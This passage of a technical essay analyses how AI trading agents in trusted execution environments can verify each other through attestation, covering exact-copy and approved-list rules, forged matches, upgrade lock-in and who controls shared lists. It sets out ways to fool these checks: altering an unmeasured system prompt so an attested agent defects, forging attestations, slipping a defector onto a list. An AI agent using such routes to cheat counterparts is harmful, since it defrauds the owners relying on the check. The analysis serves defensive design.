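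A better design has a short piece of fixed code, rather than the model, compare the measurements and send the file. The model could still find a trading partner and decide which dataset to ask for. The weights, prompt and instructions can then differ without affecting whether the file is sent, as long as the model can't alter that code, use its session key or change the file. *Proof-of-Guardrail* faces a similar risk, because an unmeasured agent that could run commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter. It suggests limiting the agent to prompts, which can't execute anything. That limit would also protect the fixed code here, but it wouldn't be enough if the model decided whether to send the file, because a prompt alone could change that decision.

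### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about programs that can change without their counterparts detecting it. In their model, a program receives a belief about which program it faces, rather than that program's text, and several programs may produce the same belief. With attestation, programs that share a measurement look the same.

A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program π it might submit, every belief μ its program might receive, and every action x, there is some program ρ such that:

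- the counterpart can't distinguish ρ from π, and
- ρ takes action x when it receives μ.

By the theorem, if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure program equilibria (those in which players don't choose their programs at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

To see why, suppose that programs A and B form an equilibrium in which both cooperate. A's owner can switch to a program that looks the same to B but defects. B receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates, and A's owner gets 3 instead of 2. The original pair therefore wasn't an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could do better by changing its action alone. Conversely, if neither player could gain by changing its action alone, two programs that always take those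 actions are an equilibrium.

The exact-copy rule doesn't secure cooperation when the agents' measurement covers everything except the system prompt and the prompt can decide the choice. A's owner can change "send the dataset if the measurements match" to "send an empty file if the measurements match". The measurement stays the same, so B still cooperates. B's owner can do the same, and then both get 0. The owners face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma even though attestation has confirmed that both agents run the same code.

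One owner with such a prompt is enough to prevent mutual cooperation, because that owner would always switch to it. The theorem covers only pure equilibria, but choosing programs at random doesn't help either. Against every counterpart, an owner earns 1 more with a prompt that always orders defection than by cooperating, so no owner would use a cooperative prompt.

The problem disappears if no two programs share a measurement, since any change would then be visible, or if fixed code makes the choice without using the prompt. Duclaux and colleagues ran prisoner's dilemma experiments with partial visibility, in which equilibria could sustain more cooperation when programs had more information about each other. They leave open whether this holds in general, because giving a program more information changes its input and may also change what it does.

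### How many forged matches the rule can tolerate

Even a complete measurement is useful only if the signature on it is genuine. Attackers have compromised attestation keys in the past, so an owner can't assume that every match is real. Physical tampering is another risk, and Arko and Asad exclude it from Kettle's threat model.

Let q be the probability that a match is forged, meaning that the counterpart presents CliqueBot's measurement but actually runs a program that defects. If CliqueBot cooperates after a match, its owner gets R with probability 1 − q and S with probability q:

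(1 − q)R + qS = 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q.

A program that always defects would get P = 0 in both cases, since a genuine CliqueBot would find a mismatch and the forger defects anyway. CliqueBot does better on average as long as

q < (R − P)/(R − S) = (2 − 0)/(2 − (−1)) = 2/3.

This limit depends on how much the owner can lose. When CliqueBot's owner loses only 1 by giving away a dataset for nothing, the limit is high, and the owner still averages 1.7 per match if one match in ten is forged. If the loss were 10, with the other payoffs unchanged, the limit would fall to 2/12, or one match in six.

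It's also easy to underestimate q, which is the share of *matches* that are forged, not the share of all counterparts who can forge. Suppose CliqueBot meets 1,000 agents, of which 20 are genuine copies and 50 are forgers. Only 5% of the agents are forgers, but they account for 50 of the 70 matches, so q is about 0.71 and CliqueBot's owner loses about 0.14 per match on average.

The calculation treats q as fixed, but owners who can forge have a reason to do so. A forger gets T = 3 against a genuine CliqueBot, while an honest copy gets R = 2, so forging is worthwhile whenever it costs less than T − R = 1 per exchange. If every owner could forge for less than that, q would rise towards 1 and CliqueBot would do worse than always defecting.

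The equilibrium proof didn't depend on T, but once forgery is possible, T determines how much a forger gains. If T were 300, a forger would gain 298 from a single exchange. A forger may also need to break into a machine only once to exploit many exchanges. If breaking in lowers the forger's payoff by 1,000 and each exchange with a genuine copy gains 1, the forger breaks even after 1,000 exchanges, provided that nobody discovers the attack and stops accepting that machine's signatures. An owner can get the same gain without breaking into anything by changing a prompt that isn't measured.

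## Accepting an approved list of measurements

CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself that runs on AMD's hardware instead of Intel's, or one that came out of a newer compiler. Its owner can avoid these false mismatches by writing down in advance the measurement of every program that should get cooperation. The program then looks for its counterpart on that list, L:

```
ListBot(attestation):
    theirs = the measurement in attestation
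    if attestation is valid and theirs is in L:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

CliqueBot is the special case in which L contains only the program's own measurement. The list of acceptable texts that Barasz and colleagues mention works the same way but contains full texts instead of hashes.

If half of the ten agents that each meet the other nine run a version with one added space, each agent gets 8 under the exact-copy rule. If both versions instead use an approved list that contains both measurements, all ten cooperate and each gets 18.

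### One defector on the list

A program that matches CliqueBot is another CliqueBot, so it has to cooperate. With an approved list, whether a program cooperates depends on how carefully the list's author chose it.

Suppose A's owner and B's owner both run programs from a shared list L, and both programs follow the list rule. The pair is a program equilibrium only if every program on L cooperates with both programs. The proof below extends Tennenholtz's argument for exact copies and does not come from a published paper.

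To begin with, both programs cooperate and each owner gets 2. Now let A's owner switch to a different program, Z.

- If Z is not on L, B's program defects, and A gets at most 0.
- If Z is on L and cooperates with B's program, A still gets 2.
- If Z is on L and defects against B's program, B's program cooperates anyway, and A gets 3.

A's owner gains only in the last case, and the same goes for B's owner. So the pair is an equilibrium exactly when no program on L defects against either program in the pair. For every pair of listed programs to be an equilibrium, every listed program must cooperate with every other and with copies of itself.

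Even a small chance of defection breaks the equilibrium. A listed program that sends an empty file once in twenty exchanges gets 3 − 0.95 = 2.05 on average against a member that always delivers, while the member gets 1.85. An agent that leaves the choice to a language model with random sampling could easily defect occasionally.

A listed program that always defects harms everyone else who uses the list. If k of the ten agents run such a program, each of them gets 30 − 3k and each of the others gets 18 − 3k. One defector therefore gets 27 and reduces the other nine from 18 to 15 each. An owner who switches to the defecting program gains 9, or 1 per exchange, no matter how many have already switched. Once seven agents have switched, the remaining three each get less than 0 and would be better off always defecting.

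An owner who gets a defector onto the list gains T − R from each exchange, as with a forged match, so a higher T gives owners more reason to try.

A program can also fail the test without anyone intending to cheat. CliqueBot, which *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* calls "Cooperate with Copies", defects against every other program on L. If it is on a shared list, it earns 3 from each other member it meets.

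Cooperating with the other members isn't sufficient either. A program that cooperates with everybody doesn't harm the other members, but its owner gets −1 against any outsider that defects. The owner of another listed program would then do better to leave the list and defect against this one, getting 3. A listed program should cooperate with everything on L and defect against everything else. Anyone who can read the code can check this one program at a time, without testing every pair.

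### When acceptance runs only one way

So far everyone has used the same list. Owners who write their own lists may disagree about whom to accept. Suppose that three programs follow the list rule with different lists:

- A lists A and B.
- B lists A, B and C.
- C lists only C.

Each program meets one copy of itself and one copy of each of the others. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row.

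| | Meets A | Meets B | Meets C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

When B meets C, B finds C on its list and sends the dataset. C doesn't find B on its list and keeps its own dataset, so B gets −1 and C gets 3. C has the highest total although it is an ordinary CliqueBot, and B has the lowest because it accepts the most programs. B's owner may have tested two copies of C against each other and listed C because they cooperated.

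B can protect itself by requiring mutual acceptance, which means cooperating with C only if each is on the other's list. B and C then each get 0 when they meet. B's total rises from 3 to 4, and C's falls from 5 to 2.

If both programs use this stricter rule, they check the same two facts and reach the same answer, so neither can cooperate while the other defects. But a program could carry a list that includes B, ignore the list and defect, so B's owner still has to know what a program's code does before approving it.

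B also needs to know which list C is using. If the list is part of C's measured code, the measurement fixes it, and B's owner can read it in advance. If C loads its list later, its measurement stays the same whatever the list contains. C's owner could then show B a list with B on it and load an empty one. B could not detect this, so it undermines cooperation just as an unmeasured system prompt does. The attestation therefore has to cover the list as well as the code. C's hardware can sign a report that includes a hash of the list, and B can ask for the list, check it against the hash and look for its own measurement.

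### Identical lists

*Secure Distributed Applications the DECENT Way* (Zheng and Arden, 2020) describes Decent, a platform that runs the parts of an application in separate SGX enclaves (Intel's name for its TEEs), which may be on machines that belong to different people. Each part holds a list of the parts it trusts, and two parts communicate only if their lists are identical.

They require this because a program can pass on the data it receives. In their example, A checks B's code and approves it. But B gets the expected hash of a third program, C, from the machine that hosts it, which supplies the hash of a malicious program instead. B then passes A's messages to the malicious program, which A could not have predicted by checking B's code.

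The same thing could happen to a dataset that B is free to forward. To be safe, A needs every program on B's list to be on A's list too. B needs the reverse, so both are safe only if the two lists are identical. Mutual acceptance is enough when each dataset stays with the agent that receives it.

Requiring identical lists brings back some of the brittleness of exact-copy rules. In the three-program example, A and B accept each other, so they earn 2 each under mutual acceptance. Under Decent's rule they would refuse to deal with each other, because B's list has one more entry than A's.

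### Two hashes that each have to come first

The obvious way to make a list part of the measured code is to write it into the program. This fails as soon as two programs list each other. Let a and b be the measurements of A and B, and let H be the hash function. Leaving out the details of how each chip measures memory,

a = H(A's other code, b)

b = H(B's other code, a).

A's author needs b to compute a, and B's author needs a to compute b. If they guess b and put the guess into A, they can compute a. Putting that value into B changes b, so the guess in A is now wrong. Correcting it changes a, which changes b again, and this repeats forever. Some pair of values may satisfy both equations, but nobody knows a practical way to find one.

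Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that hard-coding hashes works if the references never form a loop. For example, B can contain C's hash as long as C's code doesn't depend on B's. But mutual acceptance always creates a loop, because each program has to list the other.

All the solutions let A recognise B without storing b in A's measured code, but they differ in whom A must trust besides the chip's manufacturer.

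| Way out | What A's measured code contains | Whom A now trusts |
|---|---|---|
| One image with several roles | The code for every role | Nobody new, if the owner can inspect the image |
| List loaded at start | Code that loads a list and ties it to the attestation | Whoever launches A and supplies the list |
| Signed list | An auditor's public key | The auditor |
| Signer identity | A hash of the author's public key | The author, for everything that key ever signs |
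| Minimum security version number | The same hash and a number | The author, who also has to raise the number after a fix |
| Measurements computed at run time | Partial hashes or source code for the whole group | Nobody new, if the owner can inspect the group's code |

**One image with several roles.** A buyer's agent and a seller's agent can be two modes of one program. Whoever starts the program picks the mode, and the attestation records the choice. Both agents have the same measurement, so each can get its own measurement from its hardware and compare it with the other's. This is the exact-copy rule with the role in place of Tennenholtz's index. A still has to know from the code that the program can't change roles after reporting one.

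Zheng and Arden credit this approach to Beekman and colleagues. They doubt that it suits large applications, because every copy contains the code for every role. At the time, SGX had only about 90 MB of usable protected memory. An agent on Intel's hardware also can't use this approach to recognise one on AMD's.

Some chips have a field where the host can put the approved list before the program starts. The hardware then freezes the field and includes it in attestations, but leaves it out of the code's measurement. Imamura lists CONFIG_ID on SGX, MR_CONFIG_ID on TDX and HOST_DATA on SEV-SNP as examples. If the list doesn't fit, the host can put a hash of it in the field instead. The program then hashes the list it receives and uses it only if the two hashes match.

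Decent does this with certificates instead. Each machine runs a small server enclave that checks the local programs and issues each one a certificate containing its public key, its code's hash and its list. Other programs can check the same certificate repeatedly, so short sessions don't each need a fresh attestation. In Zheng and Arden's benchmark, this raised throughput by up to 7.5 times.

Whoever supplies the list can compromise this scheme. A cloud company that launches A, for example, could add a defector's measurement to the list. A can't determine from a hash alone what a program does, and B has no reason to reject A over an extra entry unless B requires identical lists. A's owner should therefore check the hash of the list in A's attestation before giving A the dataset.

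In Apache Teaclave, an open-source platform for computing on private data inside SGX enclaves, auditors examine programs' source code and binaries, then sign and publish the measurements of the programs they approve (*Mutual Attestation*). Each program has only the auditors' public keys built in. Because those keys exist before anyone builds the programs, this avoids the circularity. Each program loads the signed measurements at run time and checks the signatures before it serves any requests.

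Apache Teaclave's *Attestation in Teaclave* describes how two sides check each other when they set up an encrypted channel. Each side puts its attestation report in the certificate it presents, and the other side compares the report with the signed identities. A report is valid for an hour by default. To make testing easy, the public code includes the public and private keys of three fake auditors. If an agent went into service with those keys, anyone could use them to sign a program that the agent would accept.

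AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* proposes an online version, a "notary" that stores the approved measurements and provides them on request. It can require K of N authorised signers to approve each entry, so if K is 3 and N is 5, a dishonest owner would need three signers to approve a defector. Agents using either system have to trust the signers' judgement as well as their honesty, because an approved program that defects by accident earns the same payoff of 3 as a malicious one.

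**Signer identity.** SGX attestations include a second hash, MRSIGNER, of the program signer's public key. It stays the same across an author's versions, so two programs can contain each other's signer identities without circularity. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the register PCR8 serves the same purpose, and AWS suggests checking it for a notary whose code changes often.

This check is convenient but dangerous in a prisoner's dilemma. If A's owner also holds the key that signs A, the owner can sign a version that defects. The signer identity doesn't change, so B cooperates and A's owner gets 3. Accepting a signer that the counterpart controls in effect means accepting any program the counterpart chooses to run. The check makes sense only if the signer is someone other than A's owner who would lose more by signing a defector than the defector could earn.

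Trusting an honest author's signature is also risky, because old versions stay signed. Chen and Zhang (2020) warn in *Mage* that an attacker could run an outdated enclave with a known flaw and use it to compromise programs that trust its signer. Apache Teaclave is designed for users who don't trust the builder at all, so it always checks the exact measurement.

Approving programs by their signer also works poorly with reproducible builds. In *x86/sgx*, a message to a Linux security mailing list, Lutomirski (2019) argues that making an enclave reproducible more or less requires publishing its signing key. Anyone could then sign with that key, so nobody would want to approve programs by it. Lutomirski would have the policy approve the measurement instead.

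**A minimum security version number.** An SGX author also gives each program a product number and a security version number. An agent can require a particular signer, a particular product and a minimum security version number. Suppose version 4 has a bug that lets the host replace the outgoing dataset with an empty file. The author fixes the bug and raises the number to 5. Agents that require at least 5 then refuse the old version, even though its signature is still valid.

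This deals with Chen and Zhang's outdated enclave if the author remembers to raise the number. It does not stop a dishonest author from signing a defector and giving it any number.

**Measurements computed at run time.** The remaining approach keeps exact measurements and needs no outside party. Chen and Zhang use the fact that SGX hashes a program from beginning to end, so anyone who knows the hash's intermediate state partway through can finish the calculation from there. It works like this for two programs:

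1. Each author reserves a block of memory at the end of the program and computes the intermediate state just before that block. Call these states s_A and s_B.
2. Both authors fill their reserved block with the same data, M, which contains s_A and s_B.
3. When A wants B's measurement, it takes s_B from M and continues the hash over M.

The definition isn't circular, because s_A and s_B depend only on what comes before the block. In Chen and Zhang's prototype, each program in a group of 85 needed 62 KB of extra memory and took about 22 microseconds to derive one measurement. *Cerisier* (2026) models the protocol in a program logic, a formal system for proving what programs do. The hashes don't reveal source code, so companies can join with secret programs. A's owner then has to get B's code some other way to find out whether B cooperates.

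Imamura solves the same problem with Kleene's recursion theorem, which a text-comparing CliqueBot also uses to obtain its own text. In the version for several programs, each carries enough data to reconstruct the source of every member, so it can build a counterpart's program and measure the result. In a test on Nitro Enclaves, two small programs each took about 7 seconds to build and measure the other, compared with less than 0.1 seconds just to reconstruct and hash the source. Larger programs would probably take longer.

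The extra work makes mutual acceptance easy to check. Anyone who has one program's source can recover the source of all the others, and can see whether B's code accepts A and what B's code does next. However, every member has to show its source to the others. With Chen and Zhang's design and Imamura's current tools, changing one program also means rebuilding all of them.

### Kettle's list of releases

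Arko and Asad show what a working list might look like for Kettle, their build system. Someone who receives software from Kettle has to check that a genuine copy of Kettle built it. They need more than one reference value because the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its start-up options, the virtual machine image and Kettle itself. The list therefore has one measurement for each signed release, along with the Kettle version, the platform (SEV-SNP or TDX) and any firmware level that the platform needs.

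The user can then set a policy such as "version v or later, on platform p", with a condition on the firmware. This resembles a minimum security version number, which lets an agent accept a future release as soon as the author signs it. But Kettle's version condition only filters an explicit list, so agents won't accept a new release until someone adds its measurement.

Each release comes with a reproducible virtual machine image, so anyone can rebuild it from the public source and check the result against the published measurement before adding that measurement to their list. Users who don't want to follow every release can import a signed list from a third party, but they then have to trust that party much as Teaclave's users trust its auditors.

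For trading agents, a list organised like this would let one release on Intel's hardware cooperate with the same release on AMD's. Kettle's users can store the list wherever they like, because they check Kettle but Kettle doesn't have to check them. Trading agents would have to check each other, and each agent's list would have to contain its own release's measurements on both platforms. Writing those measurements into the release would change them, so the owners would have to load the list at startup and have the hardware attest to its hash.

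## Why a code update breaks the match

Suppose A and B both run version 1 of CliqueBot, and its author discovers that the program never checks the length of incoming messages. An oversized message can overwrite part of the program's memory and make it follow the sender's instructions. The author adds one line that rejects oversized messages and publishes the corrected program as version 2.

A's owner installs version 2 the same day. The compiler produces a different file, the hardware hashes that file as it loads, and A's measurement changes. When A next meets B, each finds a valid signature on the other's attestation but a measurement that differs from its own. Both keep their datasets, so each owner gets 0 instead of 2, even though A's program is now safer.

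The change in Critch's example was an irrelevant comment, which an owner could leave out. Leaving out a security fix is much riskier. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, explains that SGX comes with no guarantee against memory-corruption bugs. The program's developer has to fix them, which means changing the measured code.

Updates to other software can have the same effect. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists new firmware, GPU drivers, inference servers and model files among the changes that require an operator to record new values. A cloud company could therefore cause a mismatch by updating the firmware an agent runs on, even if the agent's owner has changed nothing.

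Some systems keep routine changes out of the measurement. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs one service on several TEEs. According to Microsoft's *Code Upgrade*, operators can replace a JavaScript application on CCF without the procedure for a new measurement, because members approve the application separately. For trading agents, that would be safe only if measured code outside the application decided whether to cooperate.

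### A rollout with random pairing

Suppose that a large number of agents follow the exact-copy rule and meet at random. A share p of them run version 2 and the rest still run version 1. (This model is a calculation for the dataset exchange, not a published result.) Two agents cooperate if both run version 2 or both run version 1, so the chance of cooperation is

p² + (1 − p)².

When 10% of agents have upgraded, this is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82. When half have upgraded, it is 0.5. It then rises again, but a gradual rollout has to pass through the halfway point.

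Let b be the value of the new version to its user in each exchange, whether or not the programs match. For the length check, b is the average loss that outsiders would otherwise cause by taking over the owner's agent. On average, then:

- a version 2 user gets 2p + b;
- a version 1 user gets 2(1 − p).

Upgrading pays when 2p + b > 2(1 − p), or p > 1/2 − b/4. For other payoffs, the condition is

p > 1/2 − b/(2(R − P)).

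With b = 0.4, upgrading pays only once more than 40% of agents have already done it.

| Share on version 2 | Chance of cooperation | Version 1 user gets | Version 2 user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 2.2 |

If fewer than 40% of owners have upgraded, those who have would do better to go back. The first owner to upgrade loses everything it earned by cooperating, which is 2 per exchange, and gains b per exchange from the fix, so it is better off only if b is more than 2.

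This locks owners into the old version. If everyone moved to version 2, each owner would get 2.4 instead of 2, but no owner gains by moving alone. The equilibrium proof for CliqueBot showed that nobody gains by submitting a different program, even one that would be better if everyone used it.

Some fixes give owners even less reason to upgrade. The same missing length check lets A's own host take over A's program and replace the outgoing dataset with an empty file, without changing A's measurement. Fixing this protects B rather than A. If the flaw had no other effect, b would be 0 and A's owner would wait until more than half of the agents had upgraded. An owner who planned to use the flaw would lose by fixing it.

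Owners could avoid the worst of the rollout by switching together on an agreed date. The switch can be quick. Phala's *Upgrade Procedures*, written for the cloud version of dstack, gives a downtime of two to three minutes for an application's virtual machine on Google's cloud. But under the exact-copy rule, an owner who switches late gets 0 from everyone who switched on time, and so does an owner who finds a fault in version 2 and goes back to version 1.

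### When only version 2 accepts both

Software authors often make a new version work with the old one, which is easy here. Version 1's measurement already exists when the author writes version 2, so the author can include it in version 2's code. Version 2 then cooperates with both versions, but version 1 still cooperates only with itself.

A version 2 user now gets 2 from another version 2 user and −1 from a version 1 user, which accepts the dataset and keeps its own. Before adding b, the average payoffs are

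version 2: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

version 1: 2(1 − p) + 3p = 2 + p.

Without b, the benefit of the upgrade itself, version 1 users get 3 − 2p more than version 2 users, where p is the share of agents running version 2. This gap is never less than 1. Even when 99% of agents have upgraded, the holdouts get 2.99 and everyone else gets 1.97. While less than a third of agents run version 2, their users average less than 0. Upgrading pays off only if b is larger than the gap, so b would have to be more than 3 for the first owner to upgrade and more than 1 for the last. Nobody upgrades when b = 0.4.

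Owners get more on average this way than under exact matching. When the two versions meet, their owners get 2 between them instead of nothing, so with half of the agents upgraded the average is 1.5 before b, compared with 1. But all of the gain goes to the owners who didn't upgrade.

The losses would stop if agents running the two versions accepted each other, but the payoffs would again be those in the table, with the same lock-in. The lock-in ends only if agents still running version 1 start accepting version 2.

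### Add, deploy, then remove

Those agents need an approved list that their owners can change without changing the measured code, such as a list that the program loads at startup and the hardware attests to. Suppose that all agents have such lists and require mutual acceptance. The owners can then upgrade safely in this order:

1. **Add.** Every owner adds version 2's measurement to its list while all the agents still run version 1. They already accept each other, so every exchange continues as before.
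2. **Deploy.** Owners upgrade whenever they like. Every list contains both versions, so version 1 users get 2 and version 2 users get 2 + b. Upgrading pays at any p, as long as b is positive.
3. **Remove.** When nobody runs version 1 any more, every owner deletes its measurement.

An owner who deploys version 2 too early still faces part of the lock-in. If only a share a of the lists contain version 2's measurement, the first owner to upgrade gets 2a + b instead of 2. Upgrading is better only if a > 1 − b/2, so with b = 0.4 the owner should wait until more than 80% of lists contain the new measurement.

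Removing version 1 too early can be worse. Suppose agents check only their own lists, and A's owner upgrades A and deletes version 1 from A's list while B still runs it. B sends its dataset, A keeps its own, and A's owner gets 3, so an owner can defect by editing a list. If the agents instead require mutual acceptance, both owners lose the trade, but neither gives up a dataset for nothing.

Adding the new version to the list also breaks some matches if agents require identical lists, as Zheng and Arden's Decent does. When a fraction *a* of owners have added version 2, two randomly chosen agents have identical lists with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². The owners would therefore face the original rollout problem before anyone had installed the new program.

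The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, recommends the same order in *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance* (August 2025), its guidance for operators that run many nearly identical copies of an application. Operators should add the new reference values before deployment begins, accept both versions during the rollout, and remove the old values once it succeeds. If the verifier accepts only the new version from the start, copies still waiting for the upgrade fail attestation. The guidance recommends accepting both versions during the rollout but does not require it.

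Microsoft describes how to update the code of a CCF service with three nodes. Operators register the new measurement, add three nodes that run the new code, retire the three old ones, and then remove the old code version. The service stops accepting changes to its data for only a few seconds, while it chooses a new lead node.

If the rollout fails, the Consortium advises rolling back and removing the new version from the policy. Agents on version 2 should return to version 1 before owners delete version 2 from their lists, or any agents still on version 2 will be unable to trade.

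Operators can return to version 1 only if the lists still contain its measurement. NVIDIA therefore tells operators to keep the values needed for a rollback, and Phala's instructions for returning to an older image require that its measurement still be registered. Phala also makes it optional to revoke old measurements after an upgrade, so a version with a known flaw could remain acceptable indefinitely.

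A minimum security version number has the opposite effect, because it excludes agents that return to older code. In *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post on Intel's developer forum, Scott_R_Intel explains that the number for processor updates is often called an "anti-rollback ID", because the processor refuses an update numbered lower than its current one. If trading agents required security version 2 or later, an agent whose owner returned it to version 1 after a failed upgrade would have nobody to trade with.

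The Consortium's advice is easier to follow when one operator controls the verifier's policy and can see every copy. Independent owners don't know how many agents elsewhere still run version 1, though they can count the measurements that their own counterparts present. Each owner also needs some assurance that version 2 cooperates before adding it to the approved list. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can reproduce TEE builds, notes that auditing source code and compiling it to obtain a reference value takes time and more expertise than most users have. Many owners would have to rely on somebody else to approve the change, so adding the new version to the list could easily take longer than installing it.

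Exchanges in progress also complicate removing the old version. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) considers a service in which two parties separately approve each new version. It suggests coordinating the end of the old version's authorisation with any outstanding requests, but leaves the details to future work. One option for the dataset exchange is to complete each trade under the lists in force when it began.

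Another design ensures that the old and new versions never run at once. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats an update as a move from one TEE to another on the same device. The new program must have a higher version number than the old one and the same signing key. This lets A's program pass its stored data to its successor safely, but B runs on a different device and still has to decide whether to accept the new version.

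### The cost of the overlap window

The overlap window is the period in which the approved lists contain both versions. During that time, anyone can use the missing length check in version 1 to cheat anyone else. Upgrading fixes the flaw in A's own program but doesn't protect A from B's host, which can make B's copy of version 1 send an empty file. An owner who has upgraded could also return to version 1 to exploit the flaw, which the published fix helps everyone find.

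The lists now contain a program that can defect, so cooperation during the window depends on most owners being unable or unwilling to cheat.

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 agents exploit version 1. The others get −1 instead of 2 when they meet one, which reduces their average to about 1.94 before b. As with forged matches, an owner benefits from accepting version 1 as long as exploiters make up less than two-thirds of the agents that present it. Exploiters are 2% of these agents at first. Once all but 10 of the honest agents have upgraded, they are 20 out of 30, and the owner should stop accepting version 1.

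This assumes a fixed number of exploiters, but each exchange gives other owners a reason to join them. With 300 exploiters, the honest agents would average only about 1.1, and the limit would come when 150 honest agents still ran version 1.

Owners could skip the window by deleting version 1 from their lists as soon as version 2 appears. If half of the agents have upgraded and every list contains only version 2, just a quarter of meetings lead to a trade. But this avoids lock-in, because version 1 users get nothing from anyone and do better by upgrading at once.

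How long the window should last depends on the flaw. If the flaw harms only the owners who run version 1, their counterparts lose nothing by continuing to accept that version. If it lets a host cheat, even a short window can do serious harm. The Consortium notes that an organisation's rules may require it to update all its systems by a fixed and sometimes tight deadline when a vulnerability is serious.

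### How long platform updates take

An owner can replace an agent in minutes, but fixes to the hardware's own software often take much longer. These fixes may not change the program's measurement. On SGX, for example, MRENCLAVE does not include the version of the processor's microcode (its internal software). A verifier learns the microcode version separately and has to decide whether to accept machines that lack the latest fix. This is much like deciding whether to keep version 1 on the list.

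In 2022, Van Schaik and colleagues measured the delay by downloading updates to the BIOS, a computer's start-up firmware, from six manufacturers and looking for the fixes to six SGX vulnerabilities. The median time from public disclosure to an available update ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 at Lenovo, and the middle figure among the manufacturers was 52 days. These figures don't include the time owners took to install the updates. The researchers suspected that many owners never installed them, because BIOS updates are manual and can damage a machine.

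Developers therefore had to choose between turning away users and trusting vulnerable machines. PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, used SGX to protect the discs' keys but accepted machines that Intel reported as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues extracted the attestation keys from one such machine and used them to obtain the disc keys.

Secret Network, a blockchain with encrypted transactions, used a form of exact matching. Existing nodes shared a secret with a new node only if the new node's MRENCLAVE matched theirs and its hardware passed a check for known vulnerabilities. Van Schaik and colleagues joined with a server that Intel still reported as trusted, though its flaw had been public for about two months. Their node ran the correct program and passed both checks. They then extracted the secret, which could decrypt every transaction on the network. Secret Network later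 refused machines with that flaw, but this couldn't restore the privacy of earlier transactions. Similarly, two trading owners who refuse a flawed version can't get back datasets that their agents have already sent.

Intel gives machine owners time to install its fixes before it marks unpatched machines as out of date. It warns that marking them immediately could cause services to lose a large share of their users. In 2023, the updated data that verifiers use to recognise unpatched machines normally arrived six to eight weeks after disclosure, although a verifier could ask for it sooner. *Act now* (Beekman, 2025) reports that Intel then extended the period to six months for fixes disclosed in March 2024, and to twelve for those disclosed that November. Beekman, who works for Fortanix, a company that sells confidential computing products, points out that a host could have delayed a fix for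 a year without the program's owner being able to tell. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed numbers that let verifiers distinguish old data from new.

The twelve-month period still applies. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists February 10, 2026 as the disclosure date for its latest set of TDX fixes and February 10, 2027 as the date verifiers will require them by default. So in October 2026, a verifier with the default setting still accepts TDX machines without those fixes. Installing them can be easier than installing the 2022 BIOS updates, because some hosts can update Intel's TDX module without restarting.

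A verifier can choose the "early" setting to require the fixes immediately, but its counterpart may not. Suppose A's agent uses "early", B's uses the default, and only A's machine has the fixes. B accepts A, but A refuses B. If the agents require mutual acceptance and can see each other's settings, both get 0. Otherwise, B sends its dataset and gets nothing back, even though the two programs have the same measurement.

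## Who may change the approved list

Suppose ten owners, including A's and B's, accept programs from one shared list, and A's owner can edit it. A's owner writes a program that always defects, adds its measurement to the list and loads the program into a TEE. B finds that the attestation is genuine and the measurement is on the list, so it sends its dataset. A's owner gets 3 and B's owner gets −1.

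The hardware worked correctly. Attestation lets B's owner check which code A runs without trusting A's owner, but B's owner still has to trust whoever can edit the shared list, and here that is A's owner.

Each owner could instead keep a separate list and approve every version, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* suggests for two parties. But ten owners would then each have to examine every version. A shared list saves that repeated work if the owners can agree on a rule for changing it. The rule has to cover removals too, because an owner whose program leaves the list loses 2 per exchange, and an editor could threaten removal when bargaining.

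As with a list loaded at startup, the attestation has to cover the shared list's address or its editors' keys. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Workload Governance* (2025) requires attestation to cover all security-sensitive configuration, including any set of trusted root certificates that a program loads as a setting.

### Members who vote

*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Heidi Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes CCF, a Microsoft framework that runs one service on several TEEs. Operators such as cloud companies run the machines, or nodes, but the members of a consortium, such as a group of banks, decide together which code the nodes may run. The design doesn't rely on the operators or any single member being honest.

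The members supply their voting rules when the service starts, in a JavaScript file called the constitution. They approve new measured code like this:

1. A member signs and submits a proposal that contains the new measurement.
2. The other members examine the proposal and submit signed ballots.
3. The service counts the votes. Under the default constitution, a proposal passes once more than half of all members have voted for it.
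4. The service adds the measurement to its list of permitted code and cancels the other open proposals.
5. When a new node asks to join, the service looks for the node's attested measurement on the list. It shares its secret keys with the node only if the measurement is there.

CCF writes the proposals, ballots and signatures unencrypted to its append-only ledger, so anyone with a copy can check who approved what. Howard and colleagues describe no waiting period between steps 3 and 4. An urgent fix therefore takes only as long as collecting the votes, but the list may also change while a member is away for a day.

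Trading agents would have to check the list before every exchange. CCF can issue a signed receipt proving that its ledger contains an entry, but a later entry may have cancelled that entry. A could therefore show B an old receipt for a version that the members have since removed.

With two members, "more than half" means both, so A's owner and B's owner would each have a veto. In a larger group, a majority can use the list against everyone else. Suppose six of the ten owners approve and install a program that cooperates with copies of itself but defects against the current program. When each agent meets the other nine, each of the six gets 5 × 2 + 4 × 3 = 22 instead of 18, and each of the other four gets 3 × 2 − 6 = 0.

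Howard and colleagues note that a constitution can give some members a veto or require different numbers of votes for different actions. If approvals had to be unanimous, six owners couldn't exploit the other four this way. But any one owner could then block a security fix, and an owner who profits from the flaw would have a reason to.

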